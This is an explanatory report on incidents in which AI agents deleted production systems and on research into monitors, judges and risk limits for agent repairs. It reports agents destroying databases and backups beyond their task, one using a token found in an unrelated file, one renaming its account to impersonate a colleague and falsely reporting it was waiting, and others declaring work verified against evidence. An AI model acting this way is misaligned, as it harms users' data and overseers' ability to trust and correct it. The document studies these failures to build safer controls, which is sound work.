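| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", with no human intervention | A misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change |
| Other incidents | AI tools contributed to at least two outages | No second incident affected AWS |

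The affected service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Amazon received no customer enquiries about the interruption, which suggests the effects were small, although customers may not report an outage in a spending tool. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the two sides seem to disagree mainly about where in the company it happened.

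In its reply about the December incident, Amazon disputed where the blame lay, but gave no duration and did not address the reported deletion. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agents had the same permissions as operators, and that nobody else had to review their changes.

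"User error" and "AI error" each fairly describe part of what happened. The misconfigured role permitted the deletion, and Amazon is right that it would have let a person delete the environment by hand. But if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete it.

Neither side has described Kiro's task in detail or said what happened earlier in the session. Kiro might have tried several repairs before deciding to start over, or it might have proposed deletion immediately. The published facts support the conclusion that Kiro had too much permission, but they don't show whether the session was error-prone.

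### Why an agent's confession doesn't settle the cause

The agents' own explanations would help to fill such gaps and sort the cases if they were reliable. When Crane asked, the PocketOS agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had panicked. Both statements were widely quoted.

A model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing the session history. Here that history contained the deletion, the rules against it and Crane's accusing question, so a detailed apology was a likely continuation whatever had led to the deletion. A different model given the same history could probably write an equally convincing confession to a command it had never issued.

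Parts of a confession can still be useful if someone can check them. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, and Crane confirms that the rule matched Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The agent therefore had the rule in its input and deleted the volume anyway. Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation afterwards, because the outcome cannot have shaped it. In Grigorev's case, the agent gave its reason before it ran "terraform destroy", and that reason matches the mistake about the state file.

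### Unsafe actions in recorded test runs

News reports are a poor sample of what agents do, because people rarely publicise a deletion that didn't matter. The 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues collected for TRAVERSE are a more systematic source. They used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check every run for unsafe actions, including runs that solved the task. It found 65 unsafe actions, which would mean about 2.6% of runs contained one if each was in a different run.

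None of the 65 actions was necessary for the task. The agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

In one run, an agent building a software project got the error "No space left on device". It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then completed its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent deleted installed packages that its environment depended on, and a third killed the process recording its session.

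Many of the unsafe actions happened late in long runs. As the history filled up, agents cleared files or freed other resources so that they could continue. This pattern may not justify limits that tighten as a session gets longer, because late steps differ from early ones in other ways. By then, a run has created more files, used more disk space and reached the stage where tidying up seems sensible. The full disk was an obstacle, like PocketOS's mismatched credentials, and a fresh agent facing it might have cleared the same directory.

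Human annotators had marked the step as correct for 54% of the unsafe actions, so at most 46% were on steps labelled wrong. In the TRAVERSE data that Rahman and colleagues used to train an error-finding model, only about 9% of all steps had that label. Unsafe actions and errors therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, though annotators may have marked some of these steps wrong precisely because they destroyed something.

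Rahman and colleagues don't report how many of the 65 actions came after an earlier mistake, which is the figure that matters most for a limit tied to session condition. The error rates given earlier allow a rough estimate. In the two-state chain, the probabilities are the same looking backwards as looking forwards. In computer use, a wrong step therefore has a 58.1% chance of having another wrong step just before it, and a correct step has a 5.3% chance. If unsafe actions resemble other steps with the same label, the share that directly follow a wrong step is about:

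0.46 × 58.1% + 0.54 × 5.3% ≈ 30%

With the software engineering rates, the figure is about 20%. A limit that applied only to the step after an error would therefore have blocked perhaps a fifth to a third of the unsafe actions, even with immediate detection of every error. A limit that lasted for the rest of the session would have blocked more, but it would also have restricted many harmless sessions, since 45% of the runs in the training data contained at least one wrong step.

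These figures are also optimistic because simple software has trouble recognising unsafe actions. A scan for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the 65 cases, which were revealed only by reading the whole run. The researchers also used a keyword scan to pick candidates for the AI judge, so the 77% presumably refers to a narrower scan. In the Supabase deletion, for example, the command contained no alarming word, and the danger lay in what the address referred to.

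Rahman and colleagues also ran the audit with a second AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the two judges differed considerably on how common unsafe actions were. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved had included an irreversible, destructive action. The judges agreed more closely on what the unsafe actions were like, but both belong to the same family of models and may make the same mistakes. All the runs also took place in test environments, where agents may have had more freedom to delete things than a company would allow on a live system.

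### How much each kind of limit could have prevented

A standing limit applies to every session, however well it is going. For each case, the table compares what a standing limit could have done with what a limit tied to the session's condition could have done.

| Case | Would a limit tied to the session have helped? | A standing limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Probably, if it blocked deletions outright | Protection against deleting the database |
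| SaaStr | Possibly, if it took the earlier days into account | A separate database for development |
| PocketOS | Only if one failed credential triggered it and it also blocked the stray token | A token confined to staging |
| Supabase | No, on what is known | Read-only access to the live database |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Unknown | A role without the right to delete the environment |

A limit tied to the session would probably have prevented one of the five incidents, and might have prevented two more under demanding conditions. A standing limit could have prevented all five, but only if the agent could not turn it off. Grigorev points out that anyone can switch off deletion protection from the command line, and an agent with his full credentials could have done the same.

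In most of these cases, the lasting harm was limited because the data could be recovered. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane got their data back, and the Supabase developer could restore most of his. They mainly lost time, and PocketOS's customers lost at least a day of normal business. But Grigorev's and Crane's recoveries depended on copies that the hosting company held and the customer couldn't see, so neither could have counted on getting the data back when the agent ran its command.

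The comparison is also somewhat unfair to limits tied to the session. A company that keeps its agents away from production doesn't lose its database to them, so it never appears in a list like this. The public cases come mostly from people who had left broad access open, and almost any standing limit would have helped them. None of the five incidents involves a company that had already narrowed its agents' permissions but still needed an operations agent to restart servers and change network routes. Such an agent can still do damage, and a standing limit that removed those permissions would also stop it from doing its job. If limits tied to the session add anything to good standing limits, they do so in cases like this, so the five incidents offer little evidence about their value.

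## Recognising an error-prone session while it runs

To limit a session based on how error-prone it is, a harness needs a signal it can read before the agent's next change. Nobody runs a clean copy of the session alongside every live repair for comparison, so the harness has to rely on indirect signs. It can count failed tool calls and repeated actions, and measure the length of the history. With more effort, it can compare the agent's beliefs with the real system, ask the agent whether something is wrong, or have a second model read the session.

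Most research on these signs is about detecting whether a run contained a mistake, but a permission rule should depend on whether the next action is likely to be wrong.

### What the harness can count

Failed tool calls are the easiest sign to monitor, since the harness already receives the error messages. They reveal misspelled commands and missing permissions. Rahman and colleagues used an AI model to sort 6,967 mistakes into categories. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of the mistakes, but only 35% of these were new errors. The rest followed from an earlier problem. Reasoning errors, such as misdiagnosing a cause, were new 69% of the time. A burst of failed calls is therefore often the result of an earlier wrong belief.

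This signal misses wrong commands that succeed. In some of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents gave tools made-up placeholders, including a file path called "path_to_local_copy", and the tools reported success. Checking only the latest step is also unreliable, since most of TRAVERSE's failed runs ended on a step labelled correct. Failed calls also cause false alarms, because some are part of competent work. An agent tracing a network fault, for example, may try several connections to find out which ones fail.

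Repetition is a sign that an agent is stuck. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A repetition counter would have caught the waiting within a few turns, but only after the agent had renamed its account. A counter can also miss a loop in which the agent varies its commands but keeps the same wrong diagnosis. It can raise false alarms during normal work too, because an agent waiting for a deployment to finish may properly run the same status check twenty times.

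The harness can also measure how full the history is. A nearly full history is a sign of two dangers described earlier: the agent may lose instructions in a summary, or do destructive clean-ups because it is running out of room. It is a weaker sign of ordinary mistakes. Memory failures, such as losing track of earlier information, accounted for only 1.2% of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified. In TRAVERSE's software tasks, runs without a mistake had a median of 33.5 steps, compared with 23 for flawed runs. Steps are only a rough measure of how full a history is, and the researchers selected the runs to balance the benchmark, but the comparison gives little support to a limit based on length alone. Such a limit would also take effect late, since the first mistake came by about step 7 in half of the flawed computer-use runs.

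### Evidence against the agent's beliefs

A monitor could check for observations that contradict the agent's beliefs. This directly targets false premises, which can persist through a long series of successful commands.

Wang and colleagues found such evidence in 68 of the 95 failed runs they examined, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

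The language model Claude supplied these labels, and people have not yet checked them. For 88 of the runs, existing human labels mark the decisive mistake, which may not be where the error began. Claude's judgment of where the error began was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs.

To use this signal, the harness could have the agent write down the belief that a change depends on, then check that belief with a separate query. In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent believed that the state file listed only duplicates. A query listing the file's contents would have shown the course platform.

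Comparing what an agent tells users with what the server has confirmed can reveal faults that cause no error message. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that reviews another agent's log. In the demonstration, the agent told users that their reminders were set an average of 97 seconds before the server confirmed them. Every task eventually completed, so counting crashes would not have revealed the fault. The demonstration was small, with 12 logged events from an agent built for testing, and the program reviewed the log after the session rather than during it.

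Claude also estimated, from reading the records of the 95 failures, which controls could have caught each one. Rechecking beliefs against the environment would have caught 43% of them, and an independent judge that read the unused evidence would have caught 74%. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place to test these estimates.

The signal cannot flag a session whose record contains no contrary evidence, as in the other 27 runs. It can also raise false alarms on a live system that changes by itself. If a cloud provider replaces a server during a repair, a belief that was accurate five minutes ago will fail the check, and a delayed measurement can make a successful repair look like a failure. Nobody knows how often false alarms would occur. Wang and colleagues read only failed runs, and successful runs may also contain plenty of contrary evidence.

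### The agent's own report

Asking the agent whether something has gone wrong takes almost no effort. In 17 of the 95 failed runs, the agent that had made the error or the one directing it flagged a problem. In 14 others, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", but nobody followed up.

Agents mostly notice mistakes when an error message points to them, and the harness can read that message without the agent's help. Rahman and colleagues found that agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. Noticing also made little difference to the outcome. Software agents went on to solve the task in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed the mistake, and computer-use agents did so in 18% of cases when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not.

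An agent's report of trouble is still a good reason to check its work, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that the work is sound. An agent working from a false premise will probably rely on the same premise when asked whether anything is wrong. These studies examined self-reports only in runs that had gone wrong, so they don't show how often agents report trouble when there is none.

### A second model as judge

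A second model can read the whole session and weigh these signs together. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges. Each received a task and the complete record of a run, and had to name the first wrong step or answer that there was none. The best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of the flawed software runs and 32.3% of the flawed computer-use runs. When answers within three steps counted as correct, the best results rose to about half.

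However, a permission rule mainly needs to separate flawed runs from sound ones, so it may not need the exact step. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of flawed and sound runs.

| Judge and task | First mistake found exactly | Flawed runs flagged | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 21.9% | 82% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 26.8% | 71% | 48% |
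| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 7.2% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, computer use | 32.3% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, computer use | 29.9% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.6% | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 judged computer-use runs correctly 79% of the time, but three quarters of those runs were flawed, so a judge that flagged every run would have been right 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms on software tasks but missed two thirds of the flawed runs.

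Unlike a live monitor, the judges could also read how each run ended, but they couldn't query the system as a live monitor could. Newer models may do better, although the larger models in this test had no consistent advantage.

A judge may also miss the same errors as the agent. The main example in the review *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) is a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and then judged the plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones. GPT-4 is outdated, but two current models may also make similar errors if they share training data or read the same misleading history. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend measuring a judge against an outside reference before relying on it. For infrastructure, the reference could be a test or health check that involves no model.

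Training helps. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Most steps in these runs are correct, so a lazy judge can do well by approving everything. To prevent this, the researchers based Scout's reward for flawed runs on a product:

(share of correct steps recognised) × (share of wrong steps recognised)

A judge that approves every step gets 1 × 0 = 0, whereas an average of the two shares would give it 0.5.

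The researchers report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models and was less prone to flag too much or too little. Their clearest figures come from a different job, where having Scout pick the best of several finished attempts at a task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. A company can't let an agent repair its production database several times and keep the best attempt, so these gains don't transfer directly. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also stop an agent mid-run, but they haven't tested this.

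### Errors that agents correct unaided

Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because agents fix many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents ReInBench, a dataset built from 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop software. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. Of the 1,403 errors, the agents corrected 725 (52%) without help.

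When agents corrected an error, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one correction took 78. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent showed no clear sign of noticing the error. On desktop tasks where every model tested made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44%.

A monitor that intervened after every error would therefore often interrupt an agent that was already correcting itself. To avoid this, Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will fix it. ReCoF receives the task and up to five recent steps, including the agent's reasoning, its actions, the responses and any screenshots. Several small predictors, trained on earlier errors with known outcomes, compare the new error with past patterns in the text and images. A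 language model separately assesses how hard the error will be to fix. A formula then combines these predictions. It weights each predictor according to the language model's assessment and also accounts for which model the agent uses.

ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the agent's model. A language model that was simply asked which errors would persist identified 44% to 57%. When ReCoF predicted that an error would persist, it was right about 70% of the time. But in the test, ReCoF assessed errors that annotators had already found, whereas a live monitor would first have to find them. Duan and colleagues also didn't test whether intervening on these predictions improves results.

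The ReInBench figures are a poor guide to live infrastructure because they don't measure harm done before the correction. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed a step later and reopened the airline's page, losing only a little time. An agent that sets the wrong price in an online shop and corrects it two steps later would also count as having recovered, even if customers had already placed orders. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a table, can't be corrected. ReCoF's predictions also come from errors on web pages and in documents, where a second attempt is usually possible.

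### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that 10% of sessions are error-prone, and that a monitor flags 80% of these and 10% of the healthy ones. The numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 sessions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flagged sessions, 80 (47%) are error-prone, compared with 20 of the 830 unflagged sessions (2.4%). The monitor is useful, since an alarm raises the probability that a session is error-prone from 10% to 47%. Most alarms are still false because healthy sessions are much more common.

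Whether this is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. A mild response might hold the agent's next change until an engineer has looked at it. If each check took two minutes, the 170 alarms would take just under six hours of work. A severe response might end the session and hand the job to an engineer. If each job took 45 minutes, the total would be about 128 hours, during which some services would stay broken.

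If 5% of error-prone sessions would make a seriously harmful change, the 80 correctly flagged sessions would include four of these. If each response prevented all four, the mild one would take about an hour and a half per harmful change prevented, and the severe one about 32 hours. Losing a customer database can easily be worse than losing 32 hours, but a bad setting on an internal dashboard probably isn't. The mild response would still take fairly little time per harmful change prevented even if the engineers recognised only half of the harmful changes. In both cases the monitor would miss the fifth harmful change, which would occur in one of the 20 error-prone sessions that it didn't flag.

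The hypothetical monitor is also much better than the judges in TRAVERSE. If 10% of sessions were error-prone, a monitor with GPT-5.5's rates on software tasks would raise an alarm in 577 of the 1,000 sessions, and only 14% of those alarms would be right. A monitor with Claude Opus 4.6's rates would raise about 185 alarms, 17% of them right. The comparison is rough because these judges were looking for mistakes in finished runs rather than error-prone sessions.

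Checking a session repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the steps were independent, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would flag about 25% of healthy 28-step sessions. Keeping that share to 10% would require a chance below 0.4% at each step.

### Updating the estimate during a run

A monitor can keep an estimate of the session's condition and revise it as evidence arrives, instead of making one final decision. In the example, the odds that a session is error-prone start at 1 to 9. An alarm is eight times as likely in an error-prone session as in a healthy one (80% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 8 to 9, the 47% probability found above. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise them to 64 to 9, or 88%.

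Signs of trouble in real sessions are rarely independent. One wrong file path can cause failed calls, repeated commands and a bad verdict from a judge. If the second alarm always sounds when the first one does, it adds no information, so the probability stays at 47%.

Another method is to score the agent's recent actions and give older results less weight. Samani and Atkeson recommend this kind of discounting when a model's reliability may shift without warning. A simple version updates the score after each checked action:

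new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × latest result

The latest result is 1 if the action passed its check and 0 if it failed. After a long run of successes, the discounted score is close to 1. Two failures in a row lower it to 0.64, while an ordinary average over 30 successes and two failures would be 0.94. Five more successes raise the discounted score to about 0.88.

Discounting old errors quickly works well when the agent has mistyped a command and fixed it. It is dangerous when the agent is still acting on a false premise, because harmless commands will keep passing their checks and the score will recover. The agent described earlier that built a website in the wrong folder would have scored well for most of its run. Discounting errors slowly penalises the agent for mistakes it has already fixed. Cruz halves the weight of an event every 12 hours, so an error from an hour ago still has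 94% of its original weight, even if the agent fixed it at once.

Some adaptive methods have worked in tests. Samani and Atkeson report that Kiyani and colleagues used feedback from a stronger checker to adjust how often a program checked a model's Sudoku moves. The program made fewer checks and was nearly as accurate as when it checked every move. In another system, BORA, a search program asked a language model for suggestions sooner if the model's earlier suggestions had helped. BORA's best results were up to 67% better than those of a search that relied on the model alone. But these tests involved puzzles and optimisation problems, and the review's other examples include simulated robots. None shows that these methods work on live infrastructure.

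The review also identifies a problem for any rule that removes write access. A system learns only from the outputs it uses or checks, so an agent that can no longer make changes produces no new results to score, and its low score may never recover. The harness could avoid this by continuing to check the changes the agent proposes.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a more elaborate monitor called RiskGate. It calculates an index between −1 and +1 as a weighted average of three safety margins. Half the weight goes to how closely the agent's recent tool calls and transactions match its normal pattern, 30% to whether it treats groups of people alike, and 20% to how far it is from the threshold for an emergency stop. RiskGate fits a straight line to the last 50 values to estimate when the index will reach zero. For example, if the index is 0.4 and falling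 by 0.01 with each evaluation, it would reach zero in 40 evaluations. When the index is expected to reach zero soon, RiskGate can tighten the agent's limits or stop the agent, but it can't loosen the limits.

The paper proposes RiskGate, explains its mathematics and works through two attack scenarios, but leaves measuring its performance to later work. Applying it to repair sessions would also raise difficulties. The runs in TRAVERSE averaged about 30 steps on software and computer-use tasks, so if the index started afresh with each session and changed once per step, many sessions would end before there were 50 values. An unusual outage may also require unusual tool calls, which RiskGate could mistake for deterioration. The index can also hide a breach because it is an average. If the first margin is −0.2 and the others are at their maximum of 1, the index is still 0.4. Marín and Chaudhary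 acknowledge this and also track each margin separately.

Scores based on past results are similarly weak at predicting rare disasters. An agent could pass 200 checks in a row and then delete a customer database, with nothing in its record to predict the failure. For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend using an independently verified mechanism, where one exists, to block the action regardless of the model's record.

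## Which changes are risky: reach and reversibility

A monitor estimates how likely an agent's next change is to be wrong. How much harm a wrong change would do is a separate question, and a company can answer much of it before the session starts. Suppose that trouble in a session raises the chance of a wrong change from 3% to 40%. If a wrong change causes a minute of downtime, that increase adds about 22 seconds to the expected downtime. If a wrong change takes a week to fix because a database has to be rebuilt, the same increase adds about two and a half days to the expected work.

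The harm from a mistaken change depends mainly on the change's reach, or blast radius, and on its reversibility, or how completely and quickly the company can undo it.

### Five classes of action

An agent that reads a system leaves it unchanged, and an agent that proposes a change leaves the decision to someone else. A reversible change is narrow if it affects one component and wide if it affects many systems or users. An irreversible change belongs in a class of its own, whatever its reach. The table sorts ten ordinary operations into these five classes. (A stateless service keeps no data of its own between requests, and a schema is the structure of a database's tables.)

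| Operation | Usual class | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a service's logs | Reading | The logs contain passwords |
| Drafting a new network setting | Proposing | An engineer applies it without checking |
| Restarting one copy of a stateless service | Narrow, reversible | No other copy is running |
| Scaling up by adding servers | Narrow, reversible | The new servers use up the database's connections |
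| Rolling back a release | Wide, reversible | The release has already changed the database |
| Changing a firewall rule | Wide, reversible | The new rule exposes private data |
| Moving traffic to another data centre | Wide, reversible | The other centre lacks spare capacity |
| Restarting a database | Wide, reversible | Some data exists only in memory |
| Dropping a column from a schema | Irreversible | Running software still needs the column |
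| Deleting a storage volume | Irreversible | The backup is on the same volume |

Reading is the least risky class of action only if the agent reads what it is meant to see. The PocketOS agent, for example, found the token it used in an unrelated file.

A firewall change can be easy to reverse and still have irreversible effects. If an agent opens a database to the internet for ten minutes, restoring the rule doesn't retrieve any data that strangers copied. Blocking too much also does harm. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that can recommend isolating a computer, blocking an address or disabling an account. Because these actions interrupt people's work, the system takes none of them without a person's approval.

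### How circumstances change the class

Restarting a stateless web server loses nothing if other copies keep serving customers, but restarting a database can lose data held only in memory and interrupt half-complete payments. Similarly, Bilal and colleagues say that switching to a spare front end is usually low-risk if it is stateless, but that changing which copy of a database is in charge can put writes out of order or lose some.

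A rollback can fail because the data has changed. Suppose version 2 of a shop's software splits each customer's address into three columns and deletes the old one. Version 1 still needs the old column, so if version 2 makes the shop slow, reinstalling version 1 would break it. Restoring the database from before the release would make version 1 work again, but would lose every order placed since. The shop could have avoided this by keeping the old column up to date until it no longer expected to go back. Whether a release can be reversed therefore depends on how the company prepared it, and a reversible release can become irreversible as new data arrives.

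A deletion is reversible if a backup survives and the company knows how to restore the data from it. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted.

Restoring a system also doesn't recall anything it has already sent. Software that handles orders often deals with this through a "saga", a long process in which every step has a compensating step. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that after a failure, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. If a shop reserves an item, charges a card and then can't ship, it refunds the card and releases the item. But the refund is a second payment, which may arrive days later, and the charge may have overdrawn the customer's account in the meantime. A confirmation email has no true reverse step, so the shop can only send another email.

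The risk of a change also depends on the state of the rest of the system. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rolling back a healthy copy of a service just as demand rises, which removes needed capacity. Bilal and colleagues add that a network can pass through unsafe states on the way to a correct configuration, because its devices don't all change at once. For a few seconds, traffic may loop between routers or be lost.

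The harness, or a program outside it, has to look up what a command would affect at that moment, because a list of dangerous commands can't show how far a change would reach or whether it could be undone. It also shouldn't rely on the agent's description, because the false premise behind a wrong change can make the change look safe. For example, the DataTalks.Club agent presented "terraform destroy" as a way to clean up duplicates.

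### Sorting actions in advance

Bilal and colleagues propose dividing an operations agent's possible repairs into a low-risk and a high-risk set. The low-risk set contains actions with a well-tested way to undo them. The high-risk one contains actions that have lasting side effects or undermine assumptions other software depends on, such as schema changes, broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits. Each organisation decides which actions belong in each set, and a separate policy enforces the division because a prompt can't reliably do so.

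Within the permitted set, the agent would choose the action with the lowest value of:

impact + λ × risk

The weight λ sets how heavily risk counts. An action must also pass a separate gate before it runs, however low its score. For network changes, the survey suggests a risk score with three weighted parts: the change's reach, its novelty, and the share of the affected configuration that existing tests don't cover. Under such a score, an agent would have less freedom to make a familiar change if no tests covered the part of the network it affects. Bilal and colleagues offer these formulas as templates that still need calibration, and haven't shown that they prevent damage.

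*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that a major cloud provider uses a similar classification for agents that repair routers, switches and firewalls. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking division. The system sorts actions into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive. Before each repair, it checks which customers a failed repair would harm, whether enough spare equipment exists, and whether other ongoing work could add to the damage. It blocks any action whose reach exceeds a set limit and passes the case to a person. It saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores the old one if later checks fail. If repairs for one kind of incident fail too often within a set period, the agents lose some autonomy for that kind.

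Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood incidents without human help, takes unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and has caused no harm that customers could see. Malik works for a company that does this kind of work, and the account is unaudited and does not include the number of incidents. That number matters because a short record without harm is weak evidence of safety. If n independent repairs cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% after 300 repairs and 0.01% after 30,000.

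Malik also says that automatic rollbacks followed only a small percentage of repairs. That could mean few repairs were bad, or that the checks missed some bad ones. Bilal and colleagues suggest testing rollback on changes already known to be good or bad. In their invented example, a system rolls back 18 of 20 harmful changes and two of 20 healthy ones. Someone who saw only its overall rollback rate of 50% would learn almost nothing about how well it distinguishes harmful changes from healthy ones.

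### Rehearsing a repair in a copy of the system

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which tests each repair on a simulated copy of the system. A language model first picks candidate repairs from a fixed list: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting traffic, limiting requests or rolling back a configuration. The copy is made of simple stand-ins for the real services, which replay the last five minutes of measurements, apply the repair and simulate the next 60 seconds.

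GuardedAct then estimates the repair's reach. It takes each service within three connections of the target, multiplies the service's traffic by the share of the simulated time it spent degraded, and adds up the results. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses become over 50% slower or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The next step is a "rollback confidence":

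rollback confidence = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility)

The reversibility values come from 30 hand-labelled past recoveries. They are 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. By default, GuardedAct runs a repair if the result is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

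The formula has some odd consequences. Suppose a restart has a reach of 2 and the largest reach among the other candidates is 5. The restart scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so it runs. If the restart has the largest reach on the list, it scores only 0.10 and has to wait. Adding a candidate with a larger reach can therefore get the restart approved, even though the restart is just as dangerous as before. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so it always runs, even if the simulation shows it disrupting every service. And because reversibility depends only on the type of action, restarting a database and restarting a stateless web server both get a reversibility of 0.10.

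Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application with 30 running components, taken from the DeathStarBench collection of test systems. They ran 100 trials for each of five injected faults: an overloaded processor, a five-second delay, a memory leak, an invalid request limit and an erratic network connection. They compared GuardedAct with three other methods. The first let a model of roughly GPT-4's ability run whatever it proposed. The second followed a runbook, a fixed list of repairs for known faults. The third used the same model with GuardedAct's menu but no rehearsal.

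| Method | Trials recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Rollbacks that worked | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Model with a fixed menu | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

The short menu of permitted actions by itself cut the rate of harm from 25.6% to 14.2%, more than half of the total reduction. This is encouraging for companies that can't build a copy of their systems, since a menu is much cheaper than a copy.

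The rest of the improvement is harder to interpret because GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to a person. Recovery still averaged only 61 seconds, about nine seconds longer than with the menu alone, so the trials can't have included a realistic wait for an engineer. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80% and the recovery rate fell from 94% to 65%.

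The rehearsal also depends on a correct diagnosis. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct may automatically run a repair that looks safe in the copy but targets the wrong service. An agent working from a false premise is likely to make this mistake.

### Separate limits for reach and reversibility

GuardedAct combines reach and reversibility in one number, so a good value for one can hide a bad value for the other. Dai and colleagues keep the two separate. In one of their examples, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of fixing a fault. The restart has a reach of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a reach of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

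Their system scores each repair on reach, irreversibility and uncertainty. It estimates reach from how effects spread between connected services, and irreversibility from past rollback attempts. Uncertainty is how much the predictions of five separately trained models differ. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on any one score. From the rest, it picks the repair with the best expected result, then runs it, asks a person or waits for more evidence. The system is also trained to keep the rate of "false remediations", repairs that fail or make things worse, below a level that the company chooses.

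In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. Two other methods chose to restart the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. The restart scored 0.59 for irreversibility, just over the limit of 0.55, so the system rejected it and drained the service's connections instead. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services. They injected 11 kinds of fault, including processors at full load, lost network packets, stopped components and wrong clocks. They tried repairs in isolated copies and recorded 8,320 decisions by a simulated operator who sometimes chose badly. They used most of these decisions for training.

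| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Three scores, fixed rule for asking a person | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The paper reports a 39% reduction in false remediations, from 18.3% with the runbook to 11.2% with the full system. Most of this reduction seems to come from leaving more decisions to people, which gives the system fewer chances to be wrong. If the rates are shares of all decisions, as the paper's formula implies, the full system ran a repair in at most 63.5% of cases, and at least 17.6% of those repairs failed or did harm, compared with 18.3% for the runbook. People's successes also count towards the incidents resolved.

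The separate scores appear to help the system choose which cases to hand over. When Dai and colleagues adjusted several methods to ask for help about 34% of the time, theirs had a false remediation rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. The system also worked fairly well with bad diagnoses. With a random diagnosis in 30% of incidents, its false remediation rate rose to 15.1%, still below the runbook's rate with correct diagnoses.

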